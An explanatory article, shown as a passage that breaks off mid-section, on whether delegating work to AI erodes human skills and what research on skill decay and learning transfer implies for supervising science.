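# Skill transfer and skill loss when work is delegated to AI, and what they mean for supervising research

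## What would it mean for AI to erode a person's skills?

Skill erosion through artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that people who hand work to AI systems become less able to do that work themselves, or to do other work that draws on the same abilities. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write prose and code, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on request. The concern predates these systems. Psychologists have studied it in pilots who fly on autopilot, and teachers argued over it when pocket calculators reached the classroom. The concern is broader with language models because people can delegate analysis and coming up with ideas, as well as arithmetic.

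This concern applies especially to research, because much of a young scientist's training consists of work that AI can now do. In *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, the cosmologist Roberto Trotta (2026) warned that if a chatbot prompt replaces the uncomfortable process of learning to reason like a scientist, scientists will have less of the expertise they need to supervise AI output. An astrophysicist's essay, *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), illustrates the same concern with two imaginary doctoral students. Each gets a project that should take a beginner a year, though their supervisor could finish it in a month or two. Alice reads the papers, gets stuck and debugs her own code. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the article. Both publish sound papers and do equally well by every measure the university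 keeps, but only Alice can now write the analysis from scratch or recognise when something is wrong with a plot.

Alice and Bob are inventions, so their story is a statement of the worry and no evidence for it. The argument underneath has four claims:

1. Routine tasks, such as debugging code or checking a calculation, build abilities that reach beyond those tasks.
2. Delegating the tasks to AI removes the practice.
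3. Without the practice, the abilities fade or never form.
4. People who lack the abilities cannot supervise research, which means choosing the question, judging whether work done by others or by AI is sound, and deciding what to do next.

Each of the four claims can be false even if the others are true. If a reader gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, then the chance that all four are true is about 41% (0.8⁴).

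### Where the chain can break

Whether routine tasks build wider abilities depends on transfer, which happens when what a person learns on one task carries over to another. (In machine learning, "transfer learning" means reusing a model trained on one problem for a different one.) Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the one practised, while far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with it, such as better mathematics after chess lessons. If debugging gives only near transfer, a programmer who stops debugging loses that skill and little else.

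Some working engineers think they lose more. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. One engineer said that tracking down a hard fault involves reading documents and code that don't help fix it but do build a picture of how the whole system works, and that this happens much less with AI. These accounts come from employees of the company that makes the tool, who did not answer anonymously, and nobody measured what they had learned from the extra reading.

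People who delegate may also still get plenty of practice. Another interviewee said that the AI still made them think problems through and had, if anything, sped up their learning. Some engineers occasionally did a task by hand, even though they knew the AI could do it, to maintain their skills.

A skill can fade without disappearing. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* followed beginners who had learned to stitch under a microscope. A year later, they were slower and made more errors than right after the course, but they had kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors.

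Anthropic's interviewees disagreed most openly about whether missing skills would lead to failed supervision. The company describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using AI well requires checking it, and checking it requires skills that may weaken through using it. One interviewee worried less about losing the ability to do the work alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely. Others answered that programmers have moved to higher levels of abstraction before. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand, later languages automated this, and most engineers lost a deep understanding of memory without serious harm to the profession. The comparison is weak in one respect, because programmers seldom have to check how a modern language handled memory, whereas scientists who rely on an AI's analysis do have to check the analysis. The skills needed for that checking are hard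 to list in advance, partly because much of a scientist's know-how is tacit, meaning that people show it in practice but cannot fully write it down.

If routine tasks build no skills beyond themselves, people who delegate them would still lose the ability to do those tasks, but not the higher-order thinking that research depends on: abstraction (seeing what different problems share), critical evaluation of claims and results, and the generation of new ideas. However, the worry about research does not rest on routine work alone, because people also delegate some of this higher-order work directly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a classification of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in which the kinds of thinking students most often delegated were creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%).

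### Losing a skill and never gaining one

Claim 3 combines skill decay and failure to form a skill, which are different. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Failure to form a skill means never acquiring it, because a tool did the work that would have been practice. Medical educators call these "deskilling" and "never-skilling". In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) add "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that looks like a sound one.

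A person can be experienced in one subject and a beginner in another. Fan points out that a professional programmer is a beginner with an unfamiliar code library.

Evidence that experts lose skills when they use AI does not show that beginners fail to develop them, or the reverse, because the two groups start with different knowledge and experience. Experts have usually kept practising well after first mastering a skill, which psychologists call overlearning, and this slows decay. They also know enough to notice some of the AI's mistakes, and may be able to recover a rusty skill faster than a beginner could build it. One Anthropic engineer admitted to withering skills but was unbothered, since they "could come back if they ever needed to". A trainee who never had the skill has nothing to recover, but may have more to gain if the AI explains things well. So even if the colonoscopy study is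 right that experienced doctors found fewer growths unaided after a period of working with AI, it leaves open what happens to medical students.

Researchers also need different tests for skill decay and for failure to form a skill. To show decay, they must know how well the person did before using the tool. To show that a skill failed to form, they need to compare the person with similar beginners who learned without the tool.

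Over-trust is also a separate problem from skill loss. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, note that a person who too readily accepts a machine's wrong answers stops making that error once the machine is gone, but a lost skill remains lost. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers. On a management problem that the researchers had chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, people with the AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than people without it. The AI's output had misled them, and the experiment gave no sign that they had lost any skill.

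### Handing over a step, or handing over the thinking

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a notebook, a search engine or an AI, to do part of one's thinking. Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), count setting a phone reminder and even tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Nobody could work without offloading, and often nothing important is lost. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites three experiments, each with 172 participants, in which offloading improved people's performance on the task they were doing and lowered their scores on a memory test they had not expected.

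How much a person gives up depends on what they hand over. A student using a calculator hands over the long division but still decides what to divide by what. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts this with "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny and gives up control of the reasoning. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) write that offloading becomes risky for learning when the part handed over is the part that would have built the skill.

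*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) named the two patterns, and its terms fit most of the later research. In substitute use, the AI does the work the person would have learned from, such as solving an exercise. In complement use, the person still does the work and asks the AI for hints, explanations or checks. Among students learning to program, substitute users covered more topics but understood each one less well. Complement users understood the topics better but didn't cover more of them.

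Suppose two students each use an AI assistant and hand in the same short program. One pasted in the assignment and submitted what came back. The other wrote the program line by line, asking the assistant for a hint when a loop would not stop and for an explanation of an error message. Their teacher gives both full marks, then asks what the program would do with an empty list. Only the student who wrote it can answer. Tsim and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which a second-year hospital resident had a flawless AI-generated patient note but struggled to explain the reasoning in it.

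Substitute and complement use are ways people use AI, and the product alone does not determine which one occurs. Fan distinguishes the assistance a person receives from how much of the thinking they then do. A person can click passively through a tutor that gives only hints, or take a finished answer and test it rigorously.

### Assisted output and unaided ability

The teacher's full marks were a poor guide to learning because they measured performance. In *Learning versus performance* (2015), Soderstrom and Bjork define learning as relatively lasting changes that people retain and can carry to new situations, and performance as what an observer can see during training. Early experiments on animals and on motor skills found learning with no visible change in performance, and later work found that some changes to training raise performance while reducing what people learn. One reason is that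 effort that feels like a struggle, such as recalling a fact unprompted or finding one's own mistake, often makes learning last. An AI assistant that removes this effort can therefore also reduce what people learn.

Macnamara and colleagues describe an ideal experiment. Researchers would randomly assign learners to train with or without a good AI assistant. The group with the assistant should quickly pull ahead. Researchers would then withhold the assistant from everyone and compare the groups. This is why the usual test is unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task once the tool is removed.

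In Fan's notation, K₀ is a person's unaided ability before a period of AI use, K₁ is their unaided ability afterwards, and ΔK = K₁ − K₀ is the change. A student who scores 40 on an unaided test in September and 45 in December has a ΔK of 5, even if the homework they did with AI in between earned 90. ΔK alone does not measure the AI's effect. If similar students who worked without AI went from 40 to 55, the student who used AI improved, but by about 10 points less than they would have without it.

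*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) uses this comparison to define deskilling. People are deskilled if they decide worse without the tool than they would have if they had never had it. By that definition, both the improving student and the veteran who has slipped are deskilled. This comparison is the right way to measure a tool's effect, but it cannot by itself show whether someone lost a skill or failed to develop it.

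Self-assessment can't replace testing. Soderstrom and Bjork found that people often mistake smooth performance during training for learning. Experts can make a similar mistake. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that a surgeon who operates successfully with an AI assistant has good reason to believe their own skills are as strong as ever.

Unaided tests also have weaknesses. Riva and colleagues caution that a drop in scores immediately after the tool is removed may reflect lost motivation or the change in conditions, so a test some weeks later, on new problems, is better evidence. A more basic objection is that there is no reason to test people without a tool they will always have. One Anthropic engineer complained that talk of "getting rusty" assumes coding will go back to what it was before AI, and did not think it would. The objection is a good one for someone who only needs the finished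 product. It has less force for supervision, because a supervisor who cannot judge the work independently has to rely on what the AI says about it. Even so, the most direct test of a supervisor would involve leaving the AI available, planting an error in its output and seeing whether the person finds it. Most studies so far have used less direct measures.

### How to read the studies

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the tool at random, so the groups should otherwise differ only by luck. In an observational study, they record what people do anyway. If heavy AI users then score badly, the AI may have weakened their skills, or weaker students may have relied on it more. Comparing the same people before and after they use AI has a similar flaw, since other things also change over time.

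Researchers can randomise who receives an assistant, but participants choose how to use it. When complement users in an experiment outscore substitute users, the difference may simply reflect that keener students asked for more explanations. Of the experiments that Fan reviews, three randomised the kind of help people received, and none randomised how much of the thinking people did themselves. The experiments were also small, with at most about a thousand participants each. Records of ordinary AI use cover millions of conversations but rarely include a test of what anyone learned.

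Studies of training can also mistake the effects of attention and expectation for the effects of the training. Children who take chess lessons may do better at school because of the chess, or because an adult took an interest in them and everyone expected progress. Researchers can guard against this by giving an active control group another engaging activity, such as lessons in draughts. If the chess group still does better, attention and expectation alone cannot explain the difference.

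Different studies use different tests, and researchers compare them through effect sizes. An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. (The g version corrects for a slight exaggeration in small samples.) Suppose students who practised with AI average 66 on an unaided exam, students who practised without it average 72, and the standard deviation is 12. Then

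d = (66 − 72) / 12 = −0.5.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the AI group did better than only about 31% of the other group. The effect size, d, is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Anthropic's experiment with developers learning a coding library, a gap of 17 points and a d of 0.738 imply a standard deviation of about 23 points.

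How informative an effect size is depends on the test used to measure it. Fan cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, which found an average gain of g = 0.7 from using ChatGPT. That is a large gain, but it is in performance, and reviews that treat lasting learning separately report a much less certain benefit. Another meta-analysis, in mathematics education, estimated an effect of 0.42, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72 and signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

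## How far does skill in one task carry over to another?

Schools long defended teaching Latin and geometry by arguing that hard subjects train the mind in general. This doctrine, known as formal discipline, treats attention, memory and reasoning much like muscles, which a pupil can strengthen on Latin verbs and then use in law or business. If the doctrine were true, routine research tasks would build abilities that are useful beyond those tasks, and a doctoral student who stopped debugging would lose general mental training as well as practice at debugging.

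### The experiments of 1901

The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They measured how well people did one task, trained them on a closely related task until they had clearly improved, and then tested them on the first task again.

In one experiment, six people guessed the areas of paper shapes. They then practised on rectangles alone, making one to two thousand guesses and checking the true area after each. Everyone's errors on rectangles shrank, to between 13% and 83% of their original size. But on triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, four people improved and two got worse. One of those two made errors 75% larger than before.

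Other people practised picking out certain words on a printed page. One of them spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, which cut the time needed by 30% and halved the errors. When marking other parts of speech, the same person was barely faster than before and made 50 errors instead of 15. Thorndike and Woodworth warned against relying on any single record like this one, because the test pages varied in difficulty. But across all their experiments, people improved much less on similar tasks than on the one they had practised.

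Thorndike and Woodworth's explanation became known as the theory of identical elements. It holds that someone who estimates a thousand areas forms many particular habits, each linking one kind of situation to one response, but does not improve their judgement in general. Practice at one task helps with another only through the habits that both tasks use. The less two tasks have in common, the smaller the benefit, until there is none. Thorndike and Woodworth thought that this point came sooner than people supposed.

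The element that two tasks share can be a letter of the alphabet or an idea. People who had practised finding words with both *e* and *s* gained most in accuracy on letter pairs that included one of the two. The person who improved most on the unfamiliar shapes, cutting errors by 81%, had noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it, a correction that works as well for a circle as for a rectangle.

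Counting ideas as shared elements makes the theory more plausible but also harder to refute. Unless researchers list the shared elements before the test, they can always find one afterwards if the skill carried over, and find none if it didn't.

### Chess, music and memory training

The modern successor to formal discipline is the belief that demanding activities strengthen general abilities, such as working memory (holding information in mind briefly while using it), and that these abilities help with everything else. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, but this may only mean that people with high scores are more likely to take up chess and stay with it.

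Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments that tested children's thinking and schoolwork after lessons or training. The average gains were modest, at 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training. They mostly vanished in the better studies, which used active control groups (children given a different activity). Music lessons raised scores by 0.25 when the comparison group carried on as usual, but by only 0.03 against an active control group. For working-memory training, the gain fell from 0.18 to 0.05. In the only chess study with an active control group, the gain was 0.10. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks (near transfer), by about 0.45 with either kind of control group.

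Sala, Aksayli and colleagues pooled the meta-analyses in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). The data included 1,555 effect sizes from 332 samples and almost 22,000 participants, from schoolchildren to older adults. They built three models and re-estimated each after dropping studies without active controls and after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to go unpublished.

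| Model | Samples | All studies | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Working-memory training, tested on other memory tasks (near transfer) | 99 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2. Working-memory training, tested on reasoning, language, speed and similar skills (far transfer) | 119 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3. Model 2 plus video games, music, chess and games that combine exercise with mental tasks (far transfer) | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

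Near transfer varied with age and was about twice as large in typically developing children as in adults. Far transfer did not vary. The ten sets of studies in the third model differed no more than expected by chance, so the average of zero does not seem to result from helpful and harmful programmes cancelling each other out. Sala and colleagues concluded that the lack of far transfer is a constant of human cognition.

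That is a strong conclusion to draw from this evidence. The studies measured people immediately after training, typically with about 20 people in each group, and only three of the chess samples had active controls. The correction for publication bias also involved judgement. When it gave no clear sign of a benefit, the team generally chose the estimate closest to zero, which pulls the last column towards zero. This matters less than it might, because far transfer was already down to 0.04 before any correction. (A separate meta-analysis found larger far-transfer gains from learning to program.)

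The sharpest reply, Bigand and Tillmann's *Near and far transfer* (2021), uses the data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, which covered 54 studies of music lessons, and objects to some of its active control groups. In several studies, the control children had practised recognising the sounds within words, and the researchers then tested both groups on that skill. The music pupils needed far transfer to match children who needed only near transfer, so a difference of zero does not mean that the music lessons did nothing.

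Bigand and Tillmann removed the 21 most lopsided comparisons, any studies that had not tested children beforehand, and seven outlying results, six of which favoured music. The remaining effect was 0.234, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.33. That effect would put the average music pupil ahead of about 59% of the comparison children. They also pointed out that the 2019 analysis used many of the same lopsided comparisons, so its figure for music needs recalculating.

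Their objection to the control groups is sound, but the 0.234 does not settle the matter because it mixes studies that had active control groups with studies that had none. The two kinds of study no longer differed significantly, but that is a weaker result than showing that music lessons beat some other enjoyable activity. Even if music turns out to be an exception, the near-zero results for working-memory training stand.

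All these studies ask whether a narrow activity improves broad abilities. The tasks a researcher hands to an AI may be much closer to the researcher's other work than chess is to arithmetic. Sala and colleagues see no reason why Latin grammar should make calculus easier to learn, but they think it reasonable that analytic geometry does, because it overlaps with calculus.

### When an idea does carry over

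People sometimes use an idea from one field to solve a problem in another, and psychologists know a good deal about when they do. The standard example comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays would harm neither. How can the doctor use the rays to save the patient?

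Before seeing this problem, some people read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that a small group can pass safely but a large force would set off the explosives. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive together. The doctor can likewise aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. The story and the problem share almost no details, but they have the same structure, in which a force too dangerous to send along one path can be divided and brought together at the target.

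In the most telling experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones, then tried the tumour problem. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of the 12 (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 who were not told this, only three (20%) found it, and probably only one of those three had connected the story to the problem. In a similar experiment, about 8% of people solved the problem without reading any story. The groups were tiny, but the gap was very large. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

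Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. The students without the hint could have used it, but it did not occur to them that a military story had anything to do with medicine. A research supervisor usually works without a hint too, because nobody points out when an odd result has the same cause as a fault from three years ago.

In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak gave 45 students the general's problem without its solution. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, 41% went on to solve the tumour problem, although the instructions had mentioned that the first problem might help. Among people who had read the finished solution, 76% solved it. The students' own solutions were often sketchy and mixed in with several other proposals, so the comparison isn't clean. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that people always carry over less from a solution they are shown than from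 one they work out themselves.

Comparing cases helps most. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, studied how people form a schema, an abstract description of what several problems have in common, and found that people who had read two stories with the same structure solved the tumour problem more often than people who had read one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the effect of comparing the stories from the effect of reading both. Everyone in the two key groups read about the general and about a fire chief who has a ring of people all throw buckets of water at a blaze at once. Of those who also wrote down how the stories were alike, 47% solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with 16% of those who did not.

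The benefit was easily lost. After half an hour of unrelated questionnaires, 11% of the people who had compared the stories solved the problem without a hint. After a week, 7% did, no better than people who had never seen the stories. Catrambone and Holyoak restored the effect, even after a week and in a new setting, by giving people three stories instead of two, asking detailed questions that pointed to the shared structure, and slightly rewording the tumour problem to make that structure clearer.

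Comparing cases also helps outside laboratory puzzles. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught negotiation strategies to novices. Those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately.

These experiments suggest that people do not automatically draw general principles from routine work. A student who fixes twenty bugs without asking what they have in common may gain little except practice at fixing bugs, while one who compares them is more likely to recognise a similar bug in an unfamiliar program. Someone could in principle also compare bugs that an AI had found and fixed, but the fortress experiments do not address whether that works as well as comparing bugs they fixed themselves.

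### Learning the next thing faster

Nearly all these tests measure what a person can do straight away, alone, with what they already know. In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that this is the wrong thing to measure. People at work can usually read, ask questions, try something and revise it. Earlier learning may help them pick up a new task faster, even if their first attempt is poor. Bransford and Schwartz called this preparation for future learning.

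In one of their examples, college students and ten-year-olds were asked for a plan to protect bald eagles. Both groups produced poor plans, so on an ordinary test the extra years of education would seem to have achieved nothing. The researchers then asked both groups what they would want to find out. The children asked about individual birds, such as how big they are and what they eat, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem eagles need, which is a much better start for learning the subject. The example shows that a one-shot test can miss a real difference, but not which part of the students' education produced the better questions, since the two groups also differed in age and much else.

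Thorndike and Woodworth had noticed the same gap in their own work. They wrote that practice at one task might not improve performance on another but might still make people improve at it faster. The meta-analyses of chess and memory training don't rule this out, because they cover only scores taken right after the training.

Whether skill in one task makes another easier to learn matters especially to researchers, because they spend their careers learning methods that did not exist when they were students. If years of debugging help a scientist master new software faster, a scientist who delegates debugging to AI would lose some of that advantage. The loss would not appear on a test of general reasoning, and might not appear at all until the software changed.

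### Two conclusions from weak far transfer

Skill carries over only weakly between dissimilar tasks, which supports the view that giving up one task does little harm to skill in others. But anyone who defends delegating a task on these grounds also has to accept that practising other tasks will not replace the lost skill.

The first conclusion is only partly secure, because the training studies tested the effect of adding an activity, not of removing one. If chess lessons do not raise mathematics scores, stopping the lessons probably will not lower them. But people who delegate to a language model often hand over several related tasks at once, and the theory of identical elements implies that this could weaken the skills those tasks share, since none of them would still provide practice.

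Suppose that debugging an analysis exercises four habits: reading code closely, checking units, tracing a strange number back to its source, and using a particular debugging program. Judging a colleague's graph exercises two of them, checking units and tracing strange numbers. A student who delegates only the debugging to AI still practises those two on graphs. If the student also lets the AI check the graphs, they stop practising both habits, and every other task that depends on them may suffer. This could happen even without far transfer, because it requires only that neighbouring tasks share habits and that the person has stopped doing all of those tasks.

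These studies are also weak evidence about long-term effects, because the training lasted weeks or months and a research career lasts decades. Sala and colleagues argue that even years of demanding schoolwork have only a small effect on general cognitive ability, so a short course can hardly be expected to do more. But one of the papers they cite, *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), estimated a gain of about one to five IQ points for each additional year of education. That is roughly 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations a year, and the upper end is far from trivial. School also combines many different tasks, so its effect is little evidence of what losing any single one would do. The training studies cannot show whether an effect too weak to detect after eight weeks would add up over twenty years or level off after two.

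The second conclusion holds up better where it concerns practice. The person who spent four hours marking verbs became no better at marking other parts of speech, even though the two tasks are very similar. Sala and Gobet concluded that the most effective way to acquire a skill is to train that skill. A scientist who has stopped writing code should not expect to keep the ability by writing grant proposals or instructions for an AI, except where these exercise the same habits.

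General ability is distinct from practice at other tasks. The meta-analyses found that training does not raise it, but Sala and Gobet note that it predicts success at school and at work. A clever person who needs a missing skill will probably learn it faster than most, but they still have to learn it before they can use it. Chess masters depend on tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, which a brilliant beginner has never seen. A brilliant scientist who has never met a particular kind of software fault is in a similar position.

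Researchers therefore lose more by delegating tasks that are close to the work they keep. Checking an AI's analysis code uses many of the same habits as writing and debugging it, so a scientist who delegates all the writing and debugging should expect to get worse at checking, whatever else they practise. Choosing which question to study shares fewer habits with debugging, so the evidence on far transfer gives less reason to worry that delegating debugging will weaken that skill.

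## Does learning one language help with the next?

Skill should transfer well between languages, especially related ones. French and Spanish share thousands of words and many rules of grammar, so by the theory of identical elements, skill in one should carry over to the other far more readily than skill at chess carries over to mathematics. But the similarities can also mislead learners. *Salir*, for example, means "to leave" in Spanish and "to make dirty" in French. Psychologists call the help positive transfer and the interference negative transfer.

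### From one human language to another

Someone learning a new language can draw on words with common roots, familiar grammar, reading skill, and experience in studying a language. The grammar of an earlier language can also interfere with learning the new one, as a comparison of Latin and French shows.

Haag and Stern (2003), in *In Search of the Benefits of Learning Latin*, studied 50 German women who took the same beginners' Spanish course at university. All had learned English first at school. Half had then taken Latin and half French, for an average of between five and six years. After 15 weekly lessons, they translated a 150-word German text into Spanish. The teacher who classified their mistakes did not know which language each woman had taken.

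The women who had learned French made an average of 4.0 grammar errors, compared with 5.9 for those who had learned Latin, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The French learners also made fewer vocabulary errors (2.9 compared with 3.7), though that difference could be due to chance.

A few kinds of mistake account for the whole difference in grammar. In Latin, the ending of a noun shows how it relates to the words around it. Spanish mostly does this with prepositions such as *de*. The Latin group left out about one preposition each, writing phrases like *un litro leche* instead of *un litro de leche* (a litre of milk), while nobody in the French group left out any. The Latin group also dropped auxiliary verbs and invented verb forms, some of which closely resembled Latin. Without these mistakes, the two groups made almost the same number of errors, 3.6 for Latin and 3.8 for French.

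Families had chosen between Latin and French, so the groups could have differed in other ways, although they were similar in verbal ability, interest in Spanish and time spent on homework. Both groups had studied languages for years, so general experience of language study cannot explain the gap. The study shows that French prepares people better for Spanish than Latin does. It had no group that had learned only English, so it does not show whether Latin is better or worse preparation than no foreign language.

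Haag and Stern had earlier followed 208 pupils in Nuremberg to test the broader claim that Latin trains the mind. Pupils with four years, two years or no years of Latin did not differ detectably in reasoning or in understanding texts. Those with four years were better at finding grammar mistakes in German and at combining short German sentences into complex ones, which is close to what pupils practise in Latin lessons.

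Pupils who take Latin often score higher than others, but this may be because stronger pupils choose it. *Is studying latin associated with (Non–)linguistic cognitive transfer?* (Hauspie, Duyck and colleagues, 2024) compared pupils in different years of secondary school. If Latin caused the advantage, the advantage should grow with each year of lessons, but it was smaller in the last year. Only vocabulary showed a trend consistent with transfer.

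### Reading in two languages

People who read well in their first language tend to read well in their second. *Cross-Language Transfer of Reading Comprehension* (2026) pooled 50 studies with 26,135 participants and found a correlation of 0.42 between reading comprehension in the two languages, so comprehension in the first accounts for about 18% of the variation in the second (0.42²). The correlation depended partly on whether the two languages share a writing system.

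An earlier meta-analysis, *Crosslinguistic transfer of oral language, decoding, phonological awareness and reading comprehension*, found only a small correlation across languages for vocabulary and listening, but a moderate to large one for decoding (turning letters into sounds) and for noticing the separate sounds in words. This is probably because a language has a limited number of letter–sound combinations to learn but a vast vocabulary.

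Li, Zhang and Ke (2025), in *Transfer Facilitation of Metalinguistic Awareness in Word Reading Among Dual Language Learners*, used 156 studies of schoolchildren learning English to examine how the link works. Children who were good at noticing sounds in their first language read English words better. First-language skill with spelling patterns and with the meaningful parts of words, such as prefixes, was linked to English reading only indirectly. Children with either skill in their first language tended to have the same skill in English, which was linked to better reading.

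These are correlations, and a child with a good memory or good teachers may read well in both languages without one language helping the other. *Effects of an Early Literacy Intervention for Linguistically Diverse Children* describes it as still unclear whether training these skills in one language helps children learn to read in another. The Spanish course is better evidence of transfer in one respect, because the learners' mistakes matched particular features of the language they already knew.

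### Does bilingualism improve mental control?

A much larger claim is that speaking two languages improves executive function, the mental control people use to stay focused on a task, suppress a habitual response or switch between tasks. Proponents reason that bilinguals constantly have to hold back one language while using the other, and that this practice strengthens control in general, which would be far transfer.

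If bilinguals have an advantage in executive function, it is tiny. *The Bilingual Advantage in Children's Executive Functioning Is Not Related to Language Status* (2021) combined results from more than 23,000 children and found an effect size of 0.08, which would put the average bilingual child ahead of about 53% of monolingual children. The effect became negligible after correction for publication bias. In *Bilingualism Affords No General Cognitive Advantages*, a study of 11,041 people who took 12 tests of executive function, bilinguals did better on one test and monolinguals on four.

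Some researchers dispute this reading. *Associations Between Second-Language Proficiency and Executive Functions in Autistic and Neurotypical Children* cites another meta-analysis, of 143 studies, in which a small advantage in some kinds of control remained after correcting for publication bias. *Meta-Analysis Reveals a Bilingual Advantage That Is Dependent on Task and Age* finds the benefit mainly in older adults, and notes that only some statistical tests detected publication bias in this research. Leivada (2023), in *A Classification Bias and an Exclusion Bias*, argues that an influential estimate of the bias was too high, partly because it left out dissertations and book chapters.

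The sceptics have a plausible explanation for the weak results. Paap and Majoubi (2025), in *Voir La Vie Sans Rose-Colored Glasses*, suggest that fluent bilinguals control their languages automatically, through language-specific mechanisms, and so get little practice in general control. Ellen Bialystok, the psychologist most closely associated with the bilingual advantage, now also rejects transfer as the explanation. In *Bilingualism modifies cognition through adaptation, not transfer*, she proposes that bilingual experience makes attention itself more efficient, so a benefit should appear on tasks that demand a lot of attention, whether or not they resemble using a language. She could still be right, but her account has to explain why the average effect is so close to zero.

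### Does programming teach people to think?

Advocates of teaching programming in schools make much the same claim for it that earlier educators made for Latin. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2018), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, pooled 539 effect sizes from 105 studies. The students were mostly schoolchildren, and their courses lasted 25 hours on average. Those who learned to program outscored those who did not by 0.49 standard deviations overall, close to the 0.41 that Liao and Bright found in 1991 from 65 studies.

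The effect was 0.75 on tests of programming (near transfer) and 0.47 on tests of anything else (far transfer). The near-transfer figure comes from only 13 studies and largely measures whether pupils learned what the course taught, so it does not show how much a first programming language helps with a second.

Far transfer varied with the skill tested:

| Skill tested | Effect size (g) | Plausible range |
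|---|---|---|
| Creative thinking | 0.73 | 0.27 to 1.20 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.80 |
| Metacognition (monitoring and planning one's own thinking) | 0.44 | 0.01 to 0.88 |
| Reasoning | 0.37 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| Spatial skills | 0.37 | 0.08 to 0.67 |
| Achievement in other school subjects | 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Reading and writing | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.08 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order is uncertain, except that reading and writing clearly gained little or nothing.

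These results look much better than those for chess and music, but most of the difference comes from the comparison groups. About 70% of the effect sizes compared programmers with pupils who had no alternative training, where the effect on far transfer was 0.64. Against active control groups it was 0.15, close to the 0.10 for chess and 0.03 for music in similar comparisons.

Five studies also raised the estimates by reporting gains of between 2 and almost 9 standard deviations, which are implausibly large for a short course. Without those results, the estimate for far transfer fell to 0.39 and the estimate for creative thinking to 0.52. Some of the mathematics tests also raised the estimates because they were close to the lessons. For example, children who had used Logo, a language for drawing shapes on a screen, took tests on geometry.

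The figure of 0.15 may in turn be too low. Scherer and colleagues counted a control group as active only if it received training in some cognitive skill. In one study, the control group practised reasoning and both groups then took a reasoning test. Bigand and Tillmann objected to some of the music studies for the same reason. The benefit of programming over an unrelated but equally engaging activity probably lies between 0.15 and 0.64.

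Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez-Scherer later cautioned, in *Some Evidence on the Cognitive Benefits of Learning to Code* (2021), that many of the studies were not randomised, so they cannot prove that the coding lessons caused the gains. They also wrote that transfer does not happen automatically and that teachers have to train it explicitly, which fits the experiments with the fortress story.

### Moving between programming languages

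Knowing one programming language can interfere with learning another, though programmers often expect their second language to be easy. In *Here We Go Again*, Shrestha, Botta and colleagues (2020) examined 450 questions about 18 languages on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, and found 276 instances of such interference. Because people post there when they are stuck, the study shows that interference is a common source of trouble but doesn't measure how often the switch goes smoothly.

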